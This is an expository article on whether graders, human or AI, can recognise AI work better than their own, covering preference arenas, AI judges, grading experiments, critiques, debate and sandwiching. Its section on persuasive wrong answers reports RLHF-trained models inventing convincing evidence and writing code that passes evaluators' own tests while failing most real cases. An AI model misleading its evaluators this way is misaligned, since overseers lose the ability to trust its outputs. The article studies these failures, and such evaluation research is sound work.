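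The rules probably also changed what the graders cared about. The human translation's score rose by more than nine points after graders read the rules, even though the translation itself hadn't changed. The person who wrote each rule had also written the human translation, so the rules favor it. Graders were free to disagree with a rule, but the true difference in quality may still lie between 4 and 23 points.

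AI judges without the rules did worse than the human graders. All six scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones across the test set. Models also follow the rules much better than they guess them, passing an average of 7% of the examples when they saw only the text and 90% when they also saw the rules.

Someone has to find an error before writing a rule about it, and in 2026 volunteers needed ten attempts on average to produce a valid example. If that number rises as models improve, it will measure how much harder it has become for people to find the mistakes machines still make.

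## Preference arenas, where voters choose between two models

A preference arena needs no human baseline because voters compare one model's answer with another's. A model's rating can therefore keep rising even after its work is better than any professional's. But the ratings still depend on what voters notice, and anyone can vote in the largest arena.

### How votes become ratings

The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. By its own count, Arena has collected more than 5 million votes.

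A model's plain win rate depends on which opponents it happens to meet. Arenas therefore commonly fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

This is almost the same as Thurstone's model of a grader who makes random errors, with a slightly different curve. Multiplying every β by about 174 puts the strengths on the conventional Elo scale.

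The statistical model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If voters prefer A to B in 75 of 100 votes, the odds are 3 to 1. If they prefer B to C in 60 of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1. The odds multiply, so A should beat C by 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time. Real votes rarely fit one set of strengths exactly, so the software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It usually counts a tie as half a win for each side.

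In a 2026 snapshot of Arena's text ranking, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1506 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, had 1317. The 189-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate for Claude Fable 5 of 1 / (1 + 10^(−189/400)), or 75%.

### Why ratings can stall without a top score

If voters prefer a new model to the current leader 64% of the time, its rating will be about 100 points higher. Ten such improvements would add about 1,000 points, and the rating formula has no maximum, so an arena has no baseline limit.

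Preference arenas are limited by voters' ability to recognize better work. When voters can't tell which of two answers is better, they split evenly or call ties, and the two models receive the same rating. A rating gap measures how consistently voters prefer one model, and may be a poor measure of how much better that model's work is.

Arena voters apparently saw little of the progress between Claude Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI dates to February 2026, and Fable 5, which it dates to June. In the same snapshot, Opus 4.6 had 1505 points, one fewer than Fable 5. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5's success rate was almost twice that of Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6.

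There may have been little difference for voters to see, because many requests to a chatbot are simple enough that a much weaker model can answer them well. If voters saw no difference on half of all requests and always preferred Fable 5 on the rest, Fable 5 would beat gpt-oss-20b 75% of the time, which is what the ratings imply. The ratings would look the same if voters were unable to recognize a real difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

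### Length, style and the correction for them

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, an arena for questions about scientific literature, describe a common way to correct for this. They add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of preferring A becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γZ))).

Here Z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The fitted strengths then estimate how people would vote if the answers were alike in that feature.

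For length, γ was 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, 0.27 in Vision Arena, which uses images, and 0.33 in Search Arena, where models search the web. With γ = 0.25, an answer one unit longer on the scale of the analysis would win 56% of votes against an equally strong opponent. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, far more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

As with AI judges, correcting for length can make rankings less accurate if longer answers are also better. Corrections like this can only cover features that someone has thought to measure. Arena added a control for emotional tone after recent models started to sound more expressive, and the next feature that sways voters may be harder to spot.

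### Llama 4 and training for votes

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena that it had customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower (both quoted in Willison, 2025). On SciArena, Llama 4 Maverick placed 37th of 38 models in January 2026, although most of its rivals were newer.

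Chatbot Arena let a few companies test private variants of a model and publish only the scores they liked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 variants in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Picking the best score inflates a rating even without any tuning. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

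Companies can also learn voters' tastes from arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a model can learn to do well on arena-style requests, but not that its answers to other requests improve.

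The arena had stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the rating it earned against older opponents and on older requests, so comparisons with newer models are less reliable.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began investigating after its model seemed to appear too rarely. But the incentive they describe does not depend on their figures. A developer who selects models by votes will favor whatever voters notice and like, including confident or friendly answers that are no more accurate. Developers will gain nothing from merits that voters can't see, so ratings may become less informative as developers get better at raising them.

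### Researchers as voters

SciArena tries to reduce these problems by attracting voters who know the subject. One question, for example, is about the current challenges in characterizing large RNA molecules for use in medicine. The platform finds 30 relevant passages from scientific papers and gives the same ones to two models, which write answers with citations. It then removes most formatting differences.

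By January 11, 2026, SciArena had 20,832 votes on 47 models. In the first phase, 102 researchers voted, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site later opened to the public, so not every voter is a proven expert, though it now screens for suspicious voting patterns.

Zhao and colleagues asked a second researcher from a closely related field to judge 400 of the early comparisons. The two researchers agreed 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Agreement was highest in healthcare, at 87%, and lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 78%. When researchers judged their own comparisons again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Most of the disagreement between researchers therefore seems to come from lasting differences in taste or knowledge, since carelessness would also make people contradict themselves.

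Votes from the wider community are probably less reliable. Three of the study's authors reviewed 150 of them and could not judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. They considered 9% of the remaining votes wrong and another 17% debatable.

The researchers who vote in SciArena seem to read citations more critically than the public does in Search Arena. In Search Arena, citations that failed to support the answer raised its chance of winning almost as much as citations that did (γ of 0.27 and 0.29). In SciArena, supporting citations helped (0.155) and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt (−0.154). Length also mattered less in SciArena, with a γ of 0.14. SciArena's plain formatting may account for some of these differences, and an AI model classified the citations.

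Even so, the leading model in January 2026 was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. It had 1151 points, ahead of the later GPT-5 (1123) and GPT-5.1 (1080). On the conventional scale, voters would prefer o3 to GPT-5.1 about 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 had been in only 200 comparisons, so some of the gap could be chance.

Zhao and colleagues examined 200 comparisons between o3 and other top models to find out why o3 was popular. Its answers discussed the cited papers in more detail, used more precise terminology, had a clearer structure and covered more of the topic. These are merits in a literature review, but a researcher can see most of them without opening the cited papers, so a model whose only advantage was describing those papers more accurately might gain few votes.

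### Expert prompts and expert voters

In November 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, introduced separate rankings for difficult professional questions. *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes an expert category for the kind of prompts that people at the forefront of a field would ask. Arena also sorts prompts into 23 fields and has separate rankings for eight of the largest, including law and government, medicine, and business and finance. It describes the expert ranking as based on prompts from "expert contributors". Someone who can write an expert's question is probably better than average at judging the answer, though the prompt alone does not prove this.

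The expert and general rankings can differ a lot. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares 139 models using style-corrected data from December 1, 2025.

| Model | General rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (without extended reasoning) | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

The two models were practically tied on general prompts, but Claude Opus 4.5 led by 105 points on expert prompts, which corresponds to winning 65% of votes. Models that reason at length before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the others typically lost 9. Opus 4.5 was an exception, gaining 85 points without extended reasoning and 52 with it.

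LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Harder questions could also widen the gaps, because they make a stronger model's advantage easier for any voter to see. To tell these explanations apart, an arena could show the same pairs of answers to experts and to the general public. If only the experts preferred Opus 4.5, the wider gaps would be due to the voters rather than the questions.

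A similar problem affects comparisons between professions. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong et al., 2026) analyzed more than 100,000 comparisons from Scale AI's arena, Showdown, and found that a voter's profession strongly shapes which models they prefer. But Scale Labs, which published the study, reports that lawyers relied heavily on the models for drafting, while software engineers used them for problem solving 71% of the time. Lawyers and engineers could favor different models simply because they use them for different work.

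### Emotional support

Voters and experts sometimes disagree because they are judging different things. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna respond to each of 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

The researchers distinguished three kinds of support. Suppose a woman writes that her sister missed her birthday because the sister has never cared about her. A reply can soothe her by acknowledging that this hurts, reframe the event by suggesting another reason for the absence, or endorse her view by agreeing that the sister doesn't care. According to two AI judges, both roles made the replies more soothing. Compared with replies written without a role, the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite.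 These shifts were modest, about 0.2 standard deviations or less.

Ninety-four US adults without clinical training then each read one post and its three replies. They rated the friend version 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness, the therapist version 2.78 and the version with no role 2.73. The differences were not statistically significant. If these people had voted in an arena, the three versions would probably have received similar ratings.

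The participants also missed much of the endorsement when the questionnaire included a direct question about it. Two annotators with clinical training agreed on 30 instances, and a majority of the lay participants caught 18 of them, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The annotators' agreement was weaker for endorsement (kappa of 0.40) than for soothing (0.80), so their judgments of endorsement are an uncertain standard.

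The study is good evidence that a preference vote can miss something clinicians care about. It does not show that the lay participants preferred worse replies, because the annotators recorded what each reply did, not which reply was best. Endorsement can be appropriate when someone really has been mistreated, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected anyone's well-being. The participants were also reading strangers' posts, whereas voters in a real arena judge replies to their own messages and might be more drawn to a reply that takes their side.

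### AI judges in place of voters

GDPval-AA is an arena in which language models cast all the votes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model the 220 public GDPval tasks, with web search, software for creating files and up to 250 steps per task. An AI judge then compares two models' deliverables with the models' names hidden.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 as judges. One of them decides each comparison after receiving the task, the reference files and both deliverables as text and images. Comparisons with audio or video always go to Gemini. After an initial round against varied opponents, the company mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because those verdicts provide the most information.

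The ratings come from Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, a judge picks a model with its Bradley–Terry probability p in a share η of comparisons, and with probability 1 − p in the rest. The expected win rate is then ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). If p is 82% and η is 0.9, the model would win 76% of comparisons. Crowd-BT therefore widens the gaps between ratings to correct for random errors, but it can't recover a difference that every judge misses.

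The top models have close ratings on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The table gives the highest rating for each of the six leading models.

| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Release (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 | September |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 | October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 | October |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 | September |
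| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 | November |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 | November |

The intervals of the top five entries overlap. The top 15, which include some models at more than one setting, span 136 points. With a gap of that size on the conventional Elo scale, the first entry would beat the fifteenth about 69% of the time.

The judges may give too much weight to presentation. Artificial Analysis scores presentation and analysis separately in another test, AA-Briefcase. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol led all models on presentation but was 172 points behind Claude Fable 5 on analysis. Sol met 42% of the rubric criteria, compared with Fable 5's 56%. On GDPval-AA, where the judge makes a single overall choice, the two models scored about the same.

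GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase's rubrics and analysis but lower on presentation. Its overall rating was about 80 points higher than Sol's on AA-Briefcase and about 80 points lower on GDPval-AA. The two tests use different tasks, so Astra might really be worse at the GDPval tasks. Human graders could settle this by comparing the two models' GDPval deliverables.

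Artificial Analysis's methodology for GDPval-AA does not describe checking its AI judge against human graders. According to a wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company tested whether an earlier judge, Gemini 3 Pro, favored its own work. A judge could pass that test and still prefer different work than an expert would. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested matched only 65% of SciArena's votes, excluding ties. OpenAI's own GDPval judge agreed with experts about as often.

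Artificial Analysis has used human preferences to improve a different test. In studies by the legal AI company Harvey, experts choosing between two otherwise comprehensive answers cared a lot about fabricated content. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's legal benchmark now gives no credit for a task if the deliverable contains a serious fabrication. Artificial Analysis has also removed GDPval-AA from its main index, which includes AA-Briefcase.

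On GDPval-AA, the recognition limit comes from the three AI judges. One of them, Claude Opus 5, helps rank 14 entries that scored higher than its own best entry. As with human experts, it can do this well only if judging the work is easier than producing it. The judges can also miss faults that appear only when someone uses a file, as happened with the bathroom model in the Remote Labor Index.

Artificial Analysis can replace its judges with stronger models faster than a profession can produce more capable experts. But if the new judges ranked the same deliverables differently, evaluators would need to check outcomes, or consult experts who can still tell the deliverables apart, to know whether the new ranking was more accurate.

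## Experiments on judging work beyond one's own ability

Researchers can test whether graders recognize work that is better than their own by comparing graders of different skill on work whose correct verdict is known in advance. Such experiments can also show whether graders score flawed work too high because they miss its faults or good work too low because they miss its merit.

### Students grading other students

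In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave 84 Cornell University undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. For each question, students decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or should be replaced by one of four alternatives. A few weeks later, 17 students from the lowest-scoring quarter and 19 from the highest came back, and each graded five other students' tests by estimating how many answers were right.

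The stronger students were better graders. Their grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the weaker students. The stronger students were off by about 1.8 questions per test, and the weaker students by about 3.5. Ehrlinger et al. (2008) cite a 2003 study as further evidence that poor performers are worse at telling other people's right answers from wrong ones.

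These averages don't show whether the weaker students' grades were too high or too low, but the students' estimates of their own rank suggest that the weaker ones failed to recognize better work. After seeing the other tests, the stronger students raised their estimate from about the 70th percentile to the 80th (their actual rank was the 89th). The weaker students had just graded tests that were mostly better than theirs, yet they still placed themselves around the 65th percentile, when they were actually at the 10th.

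Dunning later studied how people judge the very best performers. He has called people's failure to recognize superior knowledge the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, he describes experiments in which people graded logic tests that ranged from terrible to perfect. They correctly identified the worst tests, such as one with 4 right answers out of 20, but they thought a perfect test had only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

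According to Dunning, graders see a right answer, notice that it differs from their own, and mark it wrong. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. Suppose each question has five options, and a grader who would get 13 of the 20 right accepts only answers that match hers. She gives a perfect test 13 points. On a test with 4 right answers, she accepts about 2.6 of them. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, she also accepts about 1.4 of the 16 wrong ones, for a total of about 4.

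The same grader could still be good at choosing the better of two strong tests. If she compared the perfect test with one that had three mistakes, she would prefer the perfect one 85% of the time and call a tie 11% of the time. Low marks for the best work therefore don't prove that a win rate would level off.

The result changes if the three mistakes are common misconceptions. Suppose the grader makes the same mistake on each of those questions 40% of the time and knows the right answer 30% of the time. She would then prefer the worse test 46% of the time and the perfect one 30%. This could matter in evaluations with a human baseline, because the professional who wrote the baseline may share the grader's misconceptions.

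Adding more graders wouldn't solve this problem. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns that the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead organizations when too few people recognize the best idea.

Graders may judge professional work more accurately than multiple-choice answers because a legal memo, unlike a chosen option, usually includes reasons they can follow.

### The statistical objection

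Kruger and Dunning's paper is better known for its finding that poor performers overrate themselves, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Critics argue that much of this effect is a statistical artifact. According to Scientific American, the lowest quarter of students on the paper's logic test got about 10 of 20 questions right and the highest quarter about 17, but both groups guessed they had got about 14. If everyone makes a similar guess, low scorers will look overconfident and high scorers too modest, even if both groups are equally bad at judging themselves.

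Luck adds to the problem. Suppose a student who usually gets 12 questions right has a bad day and gets 9. If she guesses 12, she seems to overestimate herself by 3 points, although she knows her ability exactly. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* attributes this objection, known as regression to the mean, to Krueger and Mueller. It cites some of the original findings, including those from the grammar study, as evidence against the objection.

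That reply is convincing for the grading experiment. Bad luck on the first test can put a student in the wrong group, but it can't make her worse at grading someone else's test. Such misplacements would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any real difference. The experiment's small size is a bigger weakness. It compared 36 people, each correlation rested on only five tests, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The weaker students may also have made less effort on both occasions.

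*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) challenges Kruger and Dunning's explanation that judging one's own performance takes the same mental resources as performing well. But the dispute is mainly about self-assessment, and someone who doesn't know a grammar rule still can't use it to grade another person's answer.

Dunning responded to the critics in a 2025 talk, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026). He said they overlook established methods for correcting the artifact. He also described a new study in which chess players believed their official ratings understated their ability by up to 180 points on average. This is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show how well the players would judge other people's games.

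In another experiment from the talk, which is more relevant to grading, Dunning and his colleagues showed some people scientific headlines, such as one saying that pure alcohol has more calories than fat, and showed others the reverse of each headline. Exactly one of each pair is true, so unbiased readers would call half the headlines true on average. People called well over half true, so they tended to miss faults. Those who knew more about science were somewhat better at recognizing true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

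The logic tests and the headlines seem to show opposite errors. One possible reason is that people who graded a logic test could work out their own answers and marked down any that differed. Many people who read a headline about alcohol and fat have no answer of their own, so they accept what it says. If this is right, an analyst who firmly believes that the central bank caused a fall in bond prices may reject a correct explanation based on pension rules. A colleague with no opinion may accept such an explanation even if the author made up the rules.

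### Wrong answers that persuade

AI models can produce unusually convincing wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this worse. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn higher predicted ratings.

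Wen and colleagues tested small models on two tasks with known answers. For questions about long stories, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming problems, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

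The researchers trained the story models using either ratings of similar arguments or votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and source of the reward | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
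|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. The evaluators were missing faults, which would raise a model's score without any improvement in its work. In the first row, their verdicts after training were less accurate than random guessing.

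The trained story models made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the first test an evaluator tried. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort.

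These results don't show that the evaluators had reached their recognition limit. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the story questions, so careful readers could find them. The evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a story of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Wen and colleagues also did not compare evaluators of different ability.

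Later work has cast doubt on the claim that normal training causes the problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found that the story model received only a short extract of each story during training. In 86–88% of cases, the extract lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings received none of the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

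Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut off, and a limit on the length of programs may have encouraged dense code.

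According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen said the missing stories were part of the design, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. But those judges had other help, and the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. The original results are still good evidence that hurried people accept wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right without having the correct answer. They are much weaker evidence that a model that had enough information to learn the task will mislead people.

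### When graders see another verdict

Evaluators might try to help graders by showing them an AI judge's verdict, but graders may then leave its mistakes uncorrected. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. They showed each teacher a student's work with a score of 5 out of 10, and attributed the score to either a colleague or an AI system.

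The score was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair score was 8, and for others only one was correct, so it was 2. The teachers saw a list of which answers were right and wrong, then gave their own score.

| Score shown to the teacher | Average distance from the fair score, colleague label | Average distance from the fair score, AI label |
|---|---|---|
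| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label increased the error in harsh scores by 0.3 points, or 22%. It made no statistically significant difference to the error in lenient scores. The label therefore made teachers fail to credit merit, which would lower scores.

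The teachers were deferring to the earlier score, and they did so to some extent no matter who had supposedly given it. An inability to recognize right answers doesn't explain this, because the list had already identified them.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh AI scores stand because they saw the AI as competent. But teachers in the study rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers also answered the questions about competence after choosing their scores, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

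Professionals can also give an AI's opinion too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to AI predictions but also made less effort when the AI was confident.

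Graders who see a verdict without supporting reasons have little to check and can only decide how much to trust it. These experiments suggest that they often trust it too much or too little.

### Critiques and debates

A critique is more useful if it points to a specific fault that the grader can check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw critiques written by an AI model found about 50% more flaws in summaries than those who worked alone.

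In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. For code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

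These experiments show that graders miss faults and that AI can help them find more. Finding more faults should lower the scores of flawed deliverables. It can also help the better of two deliverables win a pairwise comparison, by exposing faults in the other. But a grader can't learn from a list of faults why a sound but unusual deliverable is excellent, and an invented fault on the list can lead her to mark it down.

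In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Recchia and colleagues report that Akbir Khan and colleagues trained models to be persuasive without giving them the right answers, and that debates between these models helped people find the truth. Khan's team and Wen's team used questions from the same collection of stories. Persuasive models seem more useful to a judge when an opponent can expose their weak arguments.

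Recchia and colleagues also explain why debate might fail on harder questions. A model may recognize the best answer from patterns that it cannot put into words. If another answer is easier to defend, debate rewards the model for choosing that one. The same problem could arise in professional work, where an experienced editor may know that one opening is stronger without being able to give a reason that would persuade a novice.

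To test whether help lets graders judge work they could not judge alone, researchers also need someone who can judge it unaided. In a design called *sandwiching*, researchers use a model that outperforms unassisted nonexperts but not experts. The nonexperts judge the model's answers with help, and the researchers check those judgments against the experts' answers. In a similar experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model answered exam and reading questions better than the model alone or people without it.

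The design relies on experts to supply the right verdict, so it can't show whether help improves the judgment of the best experts themselves.

### Giving graders the solution

Graders can also get help from *privileged information* that the model being graded does not see, such as a correct solution or guidelines for the particular problem. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave this information to AI judges, which then came close to the accuracy of human expert graders on Olympiad mathematics and outperformed individual human raters on Vibe-Eval, another test of AI models. A weaker model could use this method to grade a stronger one.

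A solution can help a grader notice where an argument goes wrong, or accept a surprising result because the solution confirms it. But for open-ended work, a judge that treats the solution as the only right approach could penalize a better one.

How much privileged information helps a grader also depends on its source. A teacher's solution lets an assistant grade almost as well as the teacher, but it doesn't help either of them recognize a step that the teacher wouldn't have understood. An outcome check can work beyond that limit, because a person can record a measured result without knowing how to achieve it.

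Rubrics are a less complete form of privileged information, since they tell a judge what experts looked for. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using language models to apply a rubric. The tests covered student essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to get harmful answers from models.

Giving the AI judge a single rubric worked best, reducing its average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with simpler AI judges. The best judge matched or beat a small pilot group of nonexperts at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria made the judges less accurate.

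The pilot suggests that evaluators gain little by asking nonexperts to apply a rubric when a good AI judge is available. It can't show whether AI judges are better than experts, because Dev and colleagues measured accuracy against expert scores. Average distance also treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low, so it doesn't show whether a judge misses faults or merit.

### AI judges and problems they cannot solve

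The effect of a judge's ability is easier to study with AI judges than with people, because researchers can give the same cases to models of different strength. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describes such an experiment. The researchers took 500 difficult requests with strong answers from OpenAI's o3 and had a model insert errors into the answers. For example, it changed a command that deletes inactive user accounts so that it would delete all user accounts.

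Another model revised each flawed answer twice, once with feedback that explained the error and once without. The researchers then kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. A judge comparing the two revisions should prefer the corrected one.

| Model that could fix the error only with feedback | How often the same model, as judge, preferred the corrected answer | How often Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred it |
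|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% | 54.6% |

Ties count as failures here. On the errors that Qwen3-8B could not fix alone, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly the better judge, so the judge's ability matters. Yet even Qwen3-8B chose the corrected answer about two-thirds of the time, so it could often recognize a correction that it could not make.

The second row is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash could not fix these errors alone, but they may have been subtle errors that any judge would find difficult to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's similar result is consistent with that explanation, and also with the researchers' view that the two Gemini models are close enough in ability to share many limitations.

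In these comparisons, the judges didn't recognize that one answer had fixed an error that remained in the other, which can make better work look worse. Across all 2,000 flawed answers, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revisions made without feedback, by 37.8% to 27.2%, and the rest were ties. Some of those preferences may have been reasonable, because when both revisions fixed the error, the one made without feedback could be better in other ways. This doesn't explain the selected cases in the table, where only one revision fixed the error.

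A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the judge's failures. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original answer with a version that differed only in the inserted error, it chose the original 97–99% of the time. Even if all of its misses fell among the cases in the table's second row, which were about a tenth of the total, they would explain only about a third of the judge's failures in that row. The researchers found that revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which seem to have distracted the judge.

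Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better when the researchers gave it the correct feedback. Its decisions about which revisions had fixed the error then agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). A judge's recognition limit can therefore depend on how evaluators present the work as well as on the judge's knowledge.

When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions for real users' complaints, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the answer that had resolved the complaint only 34% of the time. This figure is less reliable because the model's judgments about which complaints had been resolved agreed poorly with human annotators' judgments (kappa of 0.24).

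The researchers also tried having people compare pairs of revisions but found this too difficult to do at scale. The answers were so long that people struggled to keep track of small details, and the topics required expertise in many fields. Human graders of long professional deliverables face similar difficulties, even when they could understand every individual error.

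## Whether experts mark down correct work that is unfamiliar

An expert may give a deliverable a low grade because it has a real fault, or because it is unfamiliar to her even though it is correct. In the formal model, a penalty for unfamiliar work can make an AI model's win rate fall as its work improves. Evidence on whether experts penalize unfamiliar work comes from science, fiction and board games.

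### Four reasons for a low grade

An analyst might give a low mark to a market summary that attributes a fall in bond prices to a change in pension rules. She could have any of four reasons, and the change to the summary that should satisfy her is different for each.

| Reason for the low mark | Example | What should raise the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is wrong | Prices fell a week before anyone knew about the new rule | A correct explanation |
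| It is right but unconventional | The analyst has only ever seen such falls blamed on the central bank | Proof that the explanation is right |
| It is right but hard to follow | The explanation relies on a formula that clients won't understand | A clearer version of the same explanation |
| It looks machine-made | The analyst recognizes phrases that chatbots overuse | The same content in a different style |

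Only the unconventional summary loses marks for being unfamiliar. A complaint about clarity may be entirely fair, because clients can't use a summary they can't follow. A dislike of machine-made prose can also be partly fair, if the telltale phrases are clichés that an editor would cut.

The analyst may not know why she marked the work down. She might say an explanation is unclear when she actually doubts that it's correct, so asking her isn't enough to find out.

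### Novel research proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how experts score new ideas in medicine. They worked with a US medical school that offered prizes for research proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150, each about six pages long. The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as graders, some from inside the field and some from outside, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The graders scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

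To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal a set of standard medical keywords. The researchers then calculated what share of the possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in a large database of published research. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 22 of them were new, the share would be a third.

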